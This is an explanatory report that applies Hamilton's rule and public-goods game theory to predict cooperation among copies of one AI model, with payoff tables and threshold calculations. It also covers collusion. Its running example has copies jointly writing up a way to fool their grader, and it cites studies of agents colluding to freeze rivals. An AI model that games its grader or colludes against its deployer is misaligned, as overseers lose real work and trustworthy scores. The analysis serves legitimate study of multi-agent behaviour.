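# Does Hamilton's relatedness predict cooperation and collusion among copies of one AI model?

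## The question and the biology behind it

Companies often run many copies of one AI model at the same time, on tasks that affect each other. For example, five copies of a language model might each work on a separate programming task in a shared software environment. An automatic grader scores each copy separately. The environment's tools are badly documented, and any copy can spend part of its effort on a guide to them that the others can read. The guide raises every copy's score a little, but a copy that works on it has less effort left for its own task.

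Does being copies of one model predict that the five will write the guide? And is there a threshold number of contributors below which the group ends up with none and above which nearly everyone contributes? Evolutionary biologists have studied the same problem in relatives since the 1960s. Under their central result, Hamilton's rule, helping depends on how closely the helper and the recipient are related. Copies of a model resemble identical twins, the extreme case, but whether they count as such under the rule depends on what relatedness measures.

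### What copies share

A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. Copies of one model share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output, but they need not share anything else. Each of the five has its own prompt, history (the text it has read and written so far), task and score. A copy whose prompt advises against shared files may well behave differently from one whose prompt recommends them. So far the comparison with twins works, with the weights corresponding to the genome and the history to a twin's life experience.

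The comparison with twins works less well once developers start to branch a session. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, gave models descriptions of another agent that varied in whether it had the same weights and the same history. One description was of a "fork", which duplicates the entire history up to the moment of choice. Twins have no equivalent of a fork, which is far closer to the original than a copy with the same weights that has spent an hour on another task.

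### A public-goods game in numbers

The choice about the guide is a public-goods game, a game in which each player may pay a cost to produce a benefit that others in the group share. A player that pays is a contributor. Suppose that writing one chapter of the guide costs the writer 3 points of its own score and adds 1 point to the score of every copy, including the writer. A copy's change in score is then:

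| Other copies that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If this copy contributes | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| If it does not | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A copy scores 2 points more by not contributing, whatever the others do, because it saves 3 points and loses only the 1 point its own chapter would have earned it. Yet each of the five copies gains 2 points if they all contribute and nothing if none do.

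The game is linear. Every further contributor adds the same amount, so contributing lowers a copy's own score by 2 points in every column. Many group efforts are not linear, and tipping points arise in those. In the linear game, a copy that responds only to its own score never contributes. If copies do contribute, something must be putting weight on the other four copies' scores, and Hamilton's rule gives how large that weight has to be.

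### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the rule in 1964. Under the rule, as worded in *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015), natural selection favours a gene for a social behaviour if and only if rb > c, where c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is the relatedness between them. Costs and benefits are in units of reproductive fitness, roughly the number of offspring. J. B. S. Haldane had already joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Since r is one half for brothers and one eighth for cousins, rb only equals c in both cases, and the rule would require at least one more brother or cousin.

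*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025) gives the example of a lioness who can feed her sister's starving cub with food that would otherwise go to her own healthy one. The sister gains an offspring she would have lost, so b = 1. The lioness's own cub becomes somewhat less likely to survive, at a cost of c = ¼ of an offspring. The benefit is in the sister's offspring, so r is the relatedness between the two lionesses. For full sisters r = ½, so rb = ½, which exceeds c, and selection favours feeding the sister's cub. For half-sisters r = ¼, so rb equals c and selection favours neither choice.

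In the guide game, contributing lowers a player's own score by c = 3 − 1 = 2 and raises the other four players' combined score by b = 4. If scores counted as offspring, selection would favour contributing when 4r > 2, or r > 1/2.

The cleanest quantitative test of the rule uses artificial agents. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight small foraging robots, each with a neural network whose 33 connection strengths came from 33 genes. A robot that pushed a food item to the right wall could keep the reward for itself or give it up so that the other seven could split a different reward. The experimenters set relatedness (r) by composing the groups, from eight unrelated robots to eight clones. They crossed five values of r with five cost-benefit ratios (c/b) and ran 500 generations of selection in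 20 populations for each combination. Sharing spread where r was greater than c/b and fell to near zero where r was smaller. Where the two were equal, sharing drifted around its starting level of one half.

That is strong support, within limits the experimenters state. The payoffs were additive, meaning the value of one robot's sharing did not depend on how many others shared. Tests in nature are scarcer, largely because costs and benefits are hard to measure. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found hardly any earlier tests among vertebrates that help raise each other's young.

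Additivity matters because biologists disagree about how general the rule is. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote that it "almost never holds", and 137 researchers signed a rebuttal. Birch and Okasha think the two camps were mostly talking about different versions of the rule. If b and c are the payoffs of a particular game, the rule is exact when the payoffs simply add together and can fail otherwise. If b and c are statistical averages over a whole population, the rule is always true, but the averages can shift as the behaviour becomes more common, so a behaviour may satisfy the rule while rare and break it later. A third version, the one most theorists use, approximates these averages and assumes weak selection. Applying rb > c directly to a table of payoffs therefore gives a reliable prediction for the guide game above, but may fail for a guide that is useless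 until three copies have written their chapters.

### Counting each effect once

The rule is based on a quantity that Hamilton called inclusive fitness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe it as the effect of an individual's behaviour on its own offspring, plus the effect on others' offspring multiplied by relatedness. Hamilton's own definition starts from an individual's offspring "first stripped and then augmented". Stripping removes the effects of unusually helpful or harmful neighbours. Wild and West insist that it leaves in the average social effect across the whole population, contrary to critics who read Hamilton as removing every social effect. Augmenting then adds the harm and benefit that the individual causes to others, each multiplied by r.

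For a copy in the guide game, the sum is −2 + 4r. Counting what a copy receives from the others, instead of what it gives them, leads to the same sum. If contributors tend to be grouped with other contributors, a contributor can expect 4r more points from the other four than a non-contributor can, but it still loses 2 points by contributing. Birch and Okasha report that the two methods generally agree on which behaviour will evolve.

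Using both at once is an error because it counts the same relatedness twice. Wild and West show this with full siblings. The correct condition is ½b > c, but crediting an altruist with both the help it gives and the extra help it gets from altruistic siblings leads to b > c. In the guide game, the same error changes −2 + 4r to −2 + 8r, so contributing appears to need a relatedness of only one quarter instead of one half. The error is easy to make with copies because "the others will probably do as this one does" and "this one values the others' scores" both sound like reasons to contribute. If both restate the same relatedness, the sum should include only one of them.

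### Why relatedness is not a share of common genes

Popular accounts often say that siblings share half their genes. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected in 1978 that any two humans share more than 99% of their genes, so by the sociobiologists' logic everyone should be altruistic to everyone. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, answered with a thought experiment in which a few newcomers who help only close kin join a population of universal altruists, who help anyone. Kin altruists mostly help other kin altruists, while universal altruists help both types alike. The gene for kin altruism therefore spreads, even though nearly everyone a universal altruist helps also carries the gene for universal altruism.

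What counts, then, is whether a recipient is more likely to carry the gene than a random member of the population is. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common formula:

r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the actor and recipient carry the same variant of the gene, and Q̄ is that probability for two random members of the population. If random members match 99% of the time, relatedness r is 0 when the actor and recipient also match 99% of the time, and one half when they match 99.5% of the time. If the actor and recipient match less often than random members do, r is negative.

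The same idea can be expressed more generally as a regression, which predicts one quantity from another with a straight line. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* writes the relatedness of siblings as the covariance between their levels of cooperation divided by the variance of those levels. This is the slope of the line that predicts a partner's behaviour from one's own. For a yes-or-no trait, the slope is the difference between two probabilities. Suppose 60% of a population contributes, a contributor's partner contributes 80% of the time, and a non-contributor's partner contributes 30% of the time. Then r = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If everyone contributes, or no one does, the variance is zero and the slope is undefined.

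In some lizard species, all members descend asexually from one female. Dawkins argues that Hamilton's rule does not predict great altruism throughout such a species, although a naive reading sets r at 1 and suggests that it does. The founder had no special genes for altruism, and a new mutation for helping every lizard alike would benefit those without it as much as those with it, while only its carriers would lose fitness by helping. Nine-banded armadillos reproduce sexually, but each litter consists of identical quadruplets, so a gene for helping littermates will be present throughout some litters and absent from others. The theory therefore does predict altruism within a litter, though in 1979 nobody had good evidence on whether armadillos show it.

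Identical weights therefore do not determine r for copies of a model. Five copies would be like the lizards if the world ran only that model, but closer to an armadillo litter if they competed as a group against groups of other models and success decided which weights stayed in use. The armadillo comparison also depends on a condition Dawkins adds, that whoever receives the help must go on to reproduce or help someone who does. A worker ant gains nothing genetically by feeding a sterile sister who contributes nothing to the queen's brood.

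### Cooperation and collusion

Biologists separate cooperation from altruism. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* defines cooperation as an act that raises the fitness of both the helper and the helped, and altruism as one that raises the fitness of the helped but lowers the helper's own. Writing a chapter of the guide is therefore altruism, since the writer ends up 2 points worse off. For copies of a model, the broader everyday sense of cooperation is more convenient. It covers both cases, because in each one a copy contributes to something that the others share.

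Collusion is cooperation within a group that harms people outside it or defeats the purpose for which someone deployed the group. Suppose the five copies write up a way to fool the grader instead of a guide to the tools, at the same cost and for the same gain in points. The table and the condition r > ½ stay the same. Hamilton's rule includes the actor, the recipients and the relatedness between them, but not the company that wanted working software, unless someone adds it. So anyone who uses the rule to predict that copies will cooperate must also predict that they will collude when the payoffs are the same. Telling the two apart requires facts about the people outside the group.

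### From relatives to copies of a program

Copied minds were compared to insect colonies before today's language models existed. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates individual human brains closely enough to do their work. Companies could save such an emulation at its most productive, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Emulations that accepted deletion would be much cheaper to employ than those that resisted. If wages had fallen to the cost of computer time, even a modest advantage would let their lineage outbid the rest. Shulman expected this to produce superorganisms, groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The abstract of a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to intelligent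 programs in general.

Shulman's argument involves selection but does not use a coefficient of relatedness. He writes that the basis of the copies' willingness "is not essential" and could be a view of personal identity or devotion to a cause. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values help less than this assumes. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, copies that adapt to different tasks drift apart, and contracts and property rights secure many of the same gains more cheaply. The objection about drift applies directly to AI copies with different prompts and histories.

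Engineers have since used Hamilton's rule as a design principle for robots. Butler and Egerstedt replace fitness with a robot's progress on its task, and relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of its own. This ratio can exceed 1. Karam, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule*, apply a similar comparison to teams that lend each other robots. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) lets relatedness be any non-negative weight.

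Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, follow biology more closely. They give learning agents artificial genomes and add to each agent's reward the rewards of others, weighted by the fraction of genes that match. The agents learned to cooperate when that fraction exceeded c/b, and they all defected without the added reward. But this fraction is the raw share of matching genes that Washburn had in mind, which differs from Hamilton's relatedness. In one experiment, genomes had six genes with two variants each, and there was one agent for every possible genome, so two random agents matched at about half their genes. A stranger therefore got a weight of about one half, although its relatedness in Hamilton's sense would be about zero. In all of this work the designer chooses the weight, so the results show how to build cooperation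 in, but not what copies do when nobody has built it in.

Simulations with selection come closer to a prediction. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* found that robots always paired with their own clone evolved high rates of helping, while robots with unrelated partners evolved to avoid it. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) report what they believe is the first case of kin selection emerging on its own among continuously evolving neural-network agents. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes such a process for AI models, in which each instance is an individual, instances with the same heritable policy form a lineage, and the instances carried into the next cycle are the offspring.

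Kin selection became part of the debate about deployed language models after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which some agents running an OpenAI model appeared to give up their own score to help the group. Some people on internet forums explained this by analogy with a gene that makes an animal die to save four relatives, each of which has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. On average, two copies of that gene survive, compared with one copy of a rival gene that prevents the sacrifice. They argued that training that rewards every agent with the sum of the group's scores will likewise reinforce sacrifice whenever the sum rises.

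The arithmetic is sound, and in the guide game such a reward turns −2 into +2. But it was a guess that OpenAI had trained the model this way. Even if it had, the weight on the others' scores would come from the reward formula, so five unrelated models trained on the same sum would face the same incentive. Perrault and Wilder add that the public evidence does not show whether the agents valued the group's success for its own sake or as a means to something else. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy whose reward is opposed to its own, whereas one that helps because their goals coincide should stop.

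Predicting what the five copies will do requires a payoff that gives the losses and gains from each contribution at every number of contributors. It also requires a coefficient that weights the others' scores, and a process that changes behaviour in the direction the sum indicates, whether selection, further training or the copies' own reasoning. Where the payoffs are not linear, it requires a starting point too, because the same group may end with no contributors or with many, depending on how many it began with. Waibel and colleagues controlled all four: they fixed the rewards, set relatedness by cloning, ran 500 generations of selection and began with sharing at one half. For the five copies and their guide, only the payoff is known.

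## Step one: write down the group payoff

Two numbers were enough to fill in the table for the guide, because each chapter took 3 points from its writer and added 1 point to everyone's score. Most group efforts are less regular. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann, 2019) uses a notation that also covers irregular cases and doesn't require the players to be animals. Each of the n players in a group either contributes or does not. A contributor loses γ. When j players contribute, each recipient gets a benefit βⱼ, with β₀ = 0. For the guide, n = 5, γ = 3 and βⱼ = j.

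Describing a deployment in these symbols starts with defining the act specifically enough that an observer can tell whether each copy contributed. "Adding a finished chapter to the shared folder" is specific enough, but "helping the others" is too vague. The remaining tasks are to decide who the recipients are and to find the values β₁ to βₙ.

### Who receives the benefit

In many group efforts everyone benefits, including the contributors. For example, yeast cells that secrete a sugar-digesting enzyme feed their neighbours, whether or not the neighbours secrete any. The guide similarly benefits all five copies, since they can all read it.

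Sometimes only the non-contributors benefit. Some cells of the gut bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* burst and release substances that inflame the gut. The inflammation removes competitors of the cells that did not burst. Perrault and Wilder gave models a choice with the same structure. A model could accept the shutdown of its own instance so that another model would receive 10,000 extra credits in a fictional currency.

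Some group payoffs go only to contributors, as when animals that stay away from a hunt get no share of the kill. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) puts learning agents in a game like this. They can hunt hare, for a reward that does not depend on anyone else, or stag, which gives a larger reward if others join in and may give nothing if they don't.

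If k of the other players contribute, a player's payoff in each case is:

| Who benefits | If this player contributes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | βₖ₊₁ − γ | βₖ |
| Only non-contributors | −γ | βₖ |
| Only contributors | βₖ₊₁ − γ | 0 |

In another variant, a contributor benefits from everyone's contribution except its own. A copy that already understands a tool well enough to write about it may learn nothing from its own chapter, so it gets βₖ − γ. Peña and colleagues found that this variant behaves much like the one in which everyone benefits.

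It is easy to pick the wrong row. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed five copies of a model on a map with a dirty river and an orchard. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough, and each copy scores only for the apples it eats. Everyone can benefit from cleaning under these rules, but in one team of GPT-6 Luna copies, one copy cleared 49 cells of waste and ate no apples, while another ate 39 apples without entering the river. For the copy that cleaned, this was a benefit to non-contributors only. The same would happen with the guide if a copy that wrote a chapter had no time left to use the other chapters.

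### Synergy of scale

A group effort has synergy of scale when each further contributor adds more than the one before (positive synergy) or less (negative synergy). Peña and colleagues point to measurements of both. In yeast, each added unit of digested sugar increases growth by less than the one before, while in *Salmonella*, each added unit of inflammatory substances appears to increase inflammation by more.

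A simple way to write such a curve is the geometric form, in which the (k+1)th contributor adds βλᵏ to each recipient's benefit. The first contributor adds β, the second βλ, the third βλ² and so on. Synergy is positive if λ is above 1 and negative if it is below 1. If λ = 1, every contributor adds the same amount, as in the original guide. For any other λ the total is:

βⱼ = β(λʲ − 1) / (λ − 1)

Suppose from here on that most tasks need several tools at once, so each chapter makes the earlier ones more useful. Let β = 1 and λ = 1.5. As before, there are five copies, the cost is 3 and every copy gets the benefits. The five chapters then add 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and 5.0625 points to each copy's score.

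The payoff from an all-or-nothing good rises in a single step instead of a curve. In the river game of *SocialJax* (2025), apples grow only if at least three agents clean. A guide that is useless until it has three chapters would have β₁ = β₂ = 0, and the same positive value for β₃, β₄ and β₅. If one contributor is enough and the rest add nothing, as when any of the five copies could restart a crashed server, the game is a "volunteer's dilemma". The geometric form approaches this case as λ falls towards 0.

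Some evidence suggests negative synergy when copies of one model pool their answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) estimate that a team of N agents is worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, where ρ measures how strongly the agents' answers agree. At ρ = 0.5, five agents are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no team, however large, is worth more than 2. In their experiments, mostly with small open-weight models, teams of up to 30 debating copies levelled off at about 1.2 on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on open-ended mathematics. Of the changes they tested, only mixing different models raised the ceiling.

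These figures measure the variety of answers, not points earned, so they suggest the direction of the curve but not its values. Chapters about different tools don't necessarily overlap in this way. But if all five copies reasoned alike and chose the same tool, their chapters would overlap and the positive synergy assumed above would disappear.

A real payoff curve can also bend upward over one range and downward over another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency per agent first rose as a team grew, then fell as coordination took more effort. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose to a peak and then declined as agents were added, and that the location of the peak depended on the type of task. Both papers varied the size of the team, not the number of contributors in a team of fixed size.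 If the curve for the number of contributors has the same shape, no single λ will fit it, and the table should contain the measured values.

### The running example, with outsiders

The company that deployed the copies is not one of the five players, so it needs its own columns. Suppose each honestly earned point represents one point's worth of working software. If the copies write the guide, the company gains whatever the group gains. If they instead write up a way to fool the grader, the extra points are worth nothing to the company, and it loses the 3 points' worth of work that each contributor took from its own task.

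| Contributors (j) | Benefit to each copy (βⱼ) | Contributor's score | Non-contributor's score | Group total | Company, if a guide | Company, if a trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | −6 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 14.75 | 14.75 | −9 |
| 4 | 8.125 | 5.125 | 8.125 | 28.625 | 28.625 | −12 |
| 5 | 13.1875 | 10.1875 | – | 50.9375 | 50.9375 | −15 |

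A copy's choice moves the group from one row to the next. If three others contribute, a copy scores 4.75 without contributing and 5.125 by contributing, so writing the fourth chapter raises its writer's own score, which no chapter did in the linear game. Writing the first chapter still lowers its writer's score by 2 points. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the "minimum viable coalition size" as the smallest number of contributors at which each of them does better than if nobody had contributed. That number is three here, compared with four in the linear game.

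The trick and the guide differ only in the company's columns, which show that the trick is collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) likewise judges collusion by the objective the system was meant to serve, and assumes the auditor can't see the colluding agents' own objective. When sellers fix prices, these columns should show their customers' payoffs.

Collusion can do great harm outside the group while barely helping its members. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied a four-player river game in which agents could freeze their neighbours for five steps. In one condition, two agents colluded and could spare each other. Their score rose from 6.35 to 6.61, which could easily be due to chance, while the other two agents' score fell from 6.19 to 0.06. A table of only the colluders' payoffs would have missed this harm.

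### Measuring the curve

The values in the running example are invented. A researcher can measure real values by running the group several times, each time with a different fixed number of contributors. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Luna to check that their games were real dilemmas. They ran teams of five with 0 to 5 cooperators, three episodes for each number, and varied which copies cooperated. They then plotted the average scores of cooperators and defectors against the number of other cooperators, in a graph called a Schelling diagram.

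In the river game, a copy earned more by cooperating than by defecting when none of its teammates cooperated, but more by defecting when the other four cooperated. If cleaning deducts the same amount from a copy's score however many others clean, the first cleaner must gain more from its own cleaning, before that deduction, than the fifth does, which means negative synergy.

If a benefit reaches everyone, the symbols can be read directly from such runs. With j contributors, βⱼ is a non-contributor's score minus its score in a group with no contributors. γ is a non-contributor's score minus a contributor's score in the same run. When all five contribute, there is no non-contributor to observe, so β₅ is a contributor's gain over the no-contributor runs plus γ. The same runs also test who receives the benefit. Only contributors benefit if non-contributors' scores stay flat as contributors are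 added, and only non-contributors benefit if contributors' scores stay flat.

One weakness of Guo and colleagues' method here is that it fixes motives but not actions. The prompt told cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own score, but it did not forbid defectors from cleaning, so the number of cooperators may differ from the number of cleaners. An older experiment with learning agents, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), enforced free-riding by removing some agents' ability to clean. For the guide, the equivalent is assigning chapters to j copies and giving the others read-only access to the folder.

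A measured payoff table is only reliable for the task and group size that produced it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations and found that the effect of using several agents ranged from an 80.8% improvement on a finance task to a 70.0% decline on a planning task. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents cut the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99.8% to 73.2%, and that of o3-mini from 95.4% to 46.8%. Some quantities can be extrapolated across group sizes, but the same may not hold for a benefit curve. Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted the effective size of 30-agent teams from pilots with at most five agents, with an average error of 12% or less.

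### Straight lines fitted to curves

The simplest pilot compares a group in which nobody contributes with one in which everybody does, but it can't show how the effect of contributing changes with the number of contributors. In the running example, the first contributor loses 2 points by contributing and the fifth gains about 2.06. The pilot would show only that five contributors together add 13.1875 points to each copy's score, an average of 2.6375 per contributor. Because contributing a chapter takes 3 points from the contributor's score, that average would wrongly suggest that a copy loses 0.3625 points by contributing, however many others contribute.

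Testing copies in pairs does not solve the problem. *Evolving synergetic interactions* (Wu, Arranz and colleagues, 2016) defines synergy as the difference between a group's payoff and the sum of its pairwise interactions. A test on pairs cannot detect that difference. Here one chapter is worth 1 point to each copy and two are worth 2.5, so each pair of chapters adds an extra 0.5. Five chapters contain ten pairs, so the pairwise estimate is 5 points for the chapters plus 5 for the pairs, or 10 in total, about 3.2 below the true value.

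Many experiments with language models use linear payoffs. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents pay tokens into a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. Each token returns 0.3 to every player regardless of how many others pay, so there is no synergy of scale, although the paper calls the multiplier a "synergy factor". *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses three players and a multiplier of 1.5, so each point returns half a point to everyone. Cooperation rates from such games are weak evidence about group efforts with nonlinear payoffs. The shape of the payoff can reverse a conclusion. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) found that inequality between players could raise a group's total payoff when returns were linear, but lowered it when they had a threshold.

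### What counts as a payoff to a model

The payoffs so far have been scores, which assumes that a copy cares only about points. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested a consequence of that assumption in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Each of five commercial models played against itself in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. A player that cares only about penalties should behave the same at every scale, but cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish than if it described them as cooperative. Something besides the relative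 size of the penalties affected their choices, perhaps the wording or the form of the numbers.

Models may also have preferences that the score leaves out. Perrault and Wilder found that GPT Sol 5.6 would give up some credits to do routine data annotation instead of tutoring. A copy with a similar preference for writing documentation would have a true γ below 3, possibly below 0. Researchers can rely on a model to act as though it values a stated reward, or train it to value one, but Perrault and Wilder consider it unresolved which approach gives results that hold outside the experiment.

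The right payoffs for the table depend on what will change the copies' behaviour. If further training will change it, the entries should be the training rewards, whatever the copies want. If the copies' own reasoning will change it, the entries should reflect what the copies want, and scores are only a stand-in for that. A copy may also want other copies to succeed. That preference can go into either the payoffs or the coefficient that weights the other copies' scores, but including it in both would count it twice.

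## Step two: calculate whether cooperation holds, fails or tips

A payoff table gives every copy's score at every number of contributors, but it doesn't show how many contributors the group will end up with. To predict that, Peña and colleagues calculate what changes when one more player switches to contributing, for each possible number of existing contributors. They then average those changes over the groups a player is likely to be in. The sign of the average shows whether contribution will rise or fall.

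From here on, writing a chapter lowers the writer's score by γ = 4 points instead of 3, which makes the guide harder to get started. The rest of the running example stays the same, so the five chapters still add 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and 5.0625 points to each copy's score.

### Gains from switching

When k of the other four copies contribute, a copy scores aₖ if it contributes and bₖ if it does not, so its direct gain from contributing is dₖ = aₖ − bₖ. Contributing to the guide raises the copy's benefit from βₖ to βₖ₊₁ but subtracts γ from its score. The direct gain is therefore dₖ = Δβₖ − γ, where Δβₖ = βₖ₊₁ − βₖ.

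The other copies' scores change too, and the sum of those changes is the indirect gain, eₖ. Co-players that contribute may benefit differently from those that do not, so the general formula has two parts:

eₖ = k(aₖ − aₖ₋₁) + (n − 1 − k)(bₖ₊₁ − bₖ)

For the guide, each of the four others gains Δβₖ whether or not it contributes, so eₖ = 4Δβₖ.

The inclusive gain from switching puts the two together:

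fₖ = dₖ + κeₖ

Here κ (kappa) is scaled relatedness, the weight that a process of change gives to effects on co-players when the effect on the actor itself counts as 1. In biology it is relatedness corrected for competition among neighbours. What value it could have for copies is a separate question, and for now κ is just a number to vary. At κ = 0.25 the gains are:

| Other copies that contribute (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
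|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gain dₖ | −3 | −2.5 | −1.75 | −0.625 | 1.0625 |
| Indirect gain eₖ | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| Inclusive gain fₖ | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 6.125 |

Contributing raises a copy's own score only if all four others contribute. When the others' scores also count, with a weight of one quarter, contributing raises the weighted total if at least two others contribute.

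Replacing each entry in the payoff table with an "inclusive payoff" gives the same numbers. A player's inclusive payoff is its own score plus κ times the sum of its co-players' scores. A game among relatives is therefore mathematically the same as a different game among strangers, so theorems about games among strangers also apply to it.

### The gain function

In the model each player contributes with some probability z. If the other n − 1 players all do so independently, the number of them that contribute follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n − 1 tosses of a biased coin. The gain function is the average of the inclusive gains under that distribution:

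G(z) = P₀f₀ + P₁f₁ + … + Pₙ₋₁fₙ₋₁

where Pₖ = [(n−1)! / (k!(n−1−k)!)] × z^k × (1−z)^(n−1−k) is the probability that exactly k co-players contribute. At z = 0.5 the five probabilities for the guide are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, which gives G ≈ 0.88 at κ = 0.25. At z = 0.2 low values of k are more likely, and G ≈ −1.07.

To see why the sign matters, suppose everyone contributes with probability z until a mutant appears that contributes with probability z + δ, where δ is tiny. The mutant's own extra contributions change its payoff by δ times the average direct gain. Its relatives tend to carry the same mutation, and their extra contributions change its payoff by κδ times the average indirect gain. The total is δG(z). Peña and colleagues show that G(z) is proportional to the rate at which the mutant's chance of taking over the population rises with δ. Slightly more helpful mutants therefore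 tend to take over where G is positive, so z rises there, and it falls where G is negative.

A value of z between 0 and 1 is a resting point if G(z) = 0. It is stable if G changes from positive to negative there as z increases, because z then moves back after a small disturbance. If G changes from negative to positive, the point is unstable, and z keeps moving away after a small disturbance in either direction. Zero contribution (z = 0) is stable if G(0) = f₀ < 0, and full contribution (z = 1) is stable if G(1) = fₙ₋₁ > 0.

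The signs of the fₖ are often enough to tell whether cooperation holds, fails or tips, with no further calculation. G is a Bernstein polynomial, a type of function whose properties the same three authors used in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013). If the list of fₖ changes sign once, G crosses zero exactly once between 0 and 1. The inclusive gains in the table change sign once, from negative to positive, so the guide at κ = 0.25 has a single tipping point. No contribution and full contribution are then both stable, which is called bistability, and the unstable point between them is the helping threshold, z*.

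### A formula for the threshold

When everyone benefits and returns are geometric, Δβₖ = βλᵏ. Each co-player multiplies this increment by λ if it contributes and by 1 if it does not, so the average factor per co-player is 1 − z + λz. There are n − 1 independent co-players, and the gain function becomes:

G(z) = −γ + β[1 + κ(n−1)](1 − z + λz)^(n−1)

The square bracket is the total weight on everyone who benefits from a contribution: 1 for the contributor and κ for each of the others. Writing M for it, the outcome depends on where the ratio of cost to benefit, γ/β, falls:

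| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| γ/β is no greater than M or Mλ^(n−1) | Contributing dominates: z rises to 1 from any start |
| γ/β is no smaller than M or Mλ^(n−1) | Not contributing dominates: z falls to 0 from any start |
| Mλ^(n−1) < γ/β < M (only if λ < 1) | Coexistence: z settles at z* |
| M < γ/β < Mλ^(n−1) (only if λ > 1) | Bistability: z falls to 0 from below z* and rises to 1 from above it |

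In the last two cases:

z* = [1 − (γ / βM)^(1/(n−1))] / (1 − λ)

For the guide, this simplifies to z* = 2[(4/M)^(1/4) − 1], with M = 1 + 4κ. The threshold is about 0.83 at κ = 0, 0.38 at κ = 0.25 and 0.15 at κ = 0.5. At κ = 0.75, M is 4, so the net payoff from a first chapter is zero and the threshold falls to zero. The linear game at the start of the report, with γ = 3 and λ = 1, provides a check. Contributing dominates there when 1 + 4κ > 3, or κ > 1/2, which matches the condition from Hamilton's rule.

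The threshold is a probability of contributing, not a number of contributors. If every copy contributes with probability 0.38, a group of five has 1.9 contributors on average, but one group may have none and another may have four.

Coexistence would arise if the chapters overlapped. With λ = 0.7, a first chapter is worth 1 point to each copy and a second only 0.7. Even at κ = 1, where each copy counts the others' scores as much as its own, z* is only about 0.18. Each chapter costs 4 points, and the group gains 5 from the first but only 3.5 from the second, so one writer is best. Copies that choose independently can't ensure that exactly one writes. If each contributes 18% of the time, about 37% of groups end up with no guide.

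### What moves the threshold

Each row below changes one feature of the running example. "All" means that z rises to 1 from any starting value, and "none" means that it falls to 0 from any starting value.

| Setting | κ = 0 | κ = 0.25 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (γ = 4, n = 5, λ = 1.5) | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.15 | all |
| Cheaper chapters (γ = 3) | 0.63 | 0.21 | all | all |
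| Costlier chapters (γ = 5) | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| More copies (n = 10) | 0.33 | 0.05 | all | all |
| Weaker synergy (λ = 1.25) | none | 0.76 | 0.30 | all |
| Stronger synergy (λ = 2) | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.07 | all |

Stronger synergy lowers the threshold but does not change the κ at which it disappears. The threshold disappears once a chapter is worth writing even if nobody else writes one, and synergy adds nothing to a lone chapter because there are no others to combine it with.

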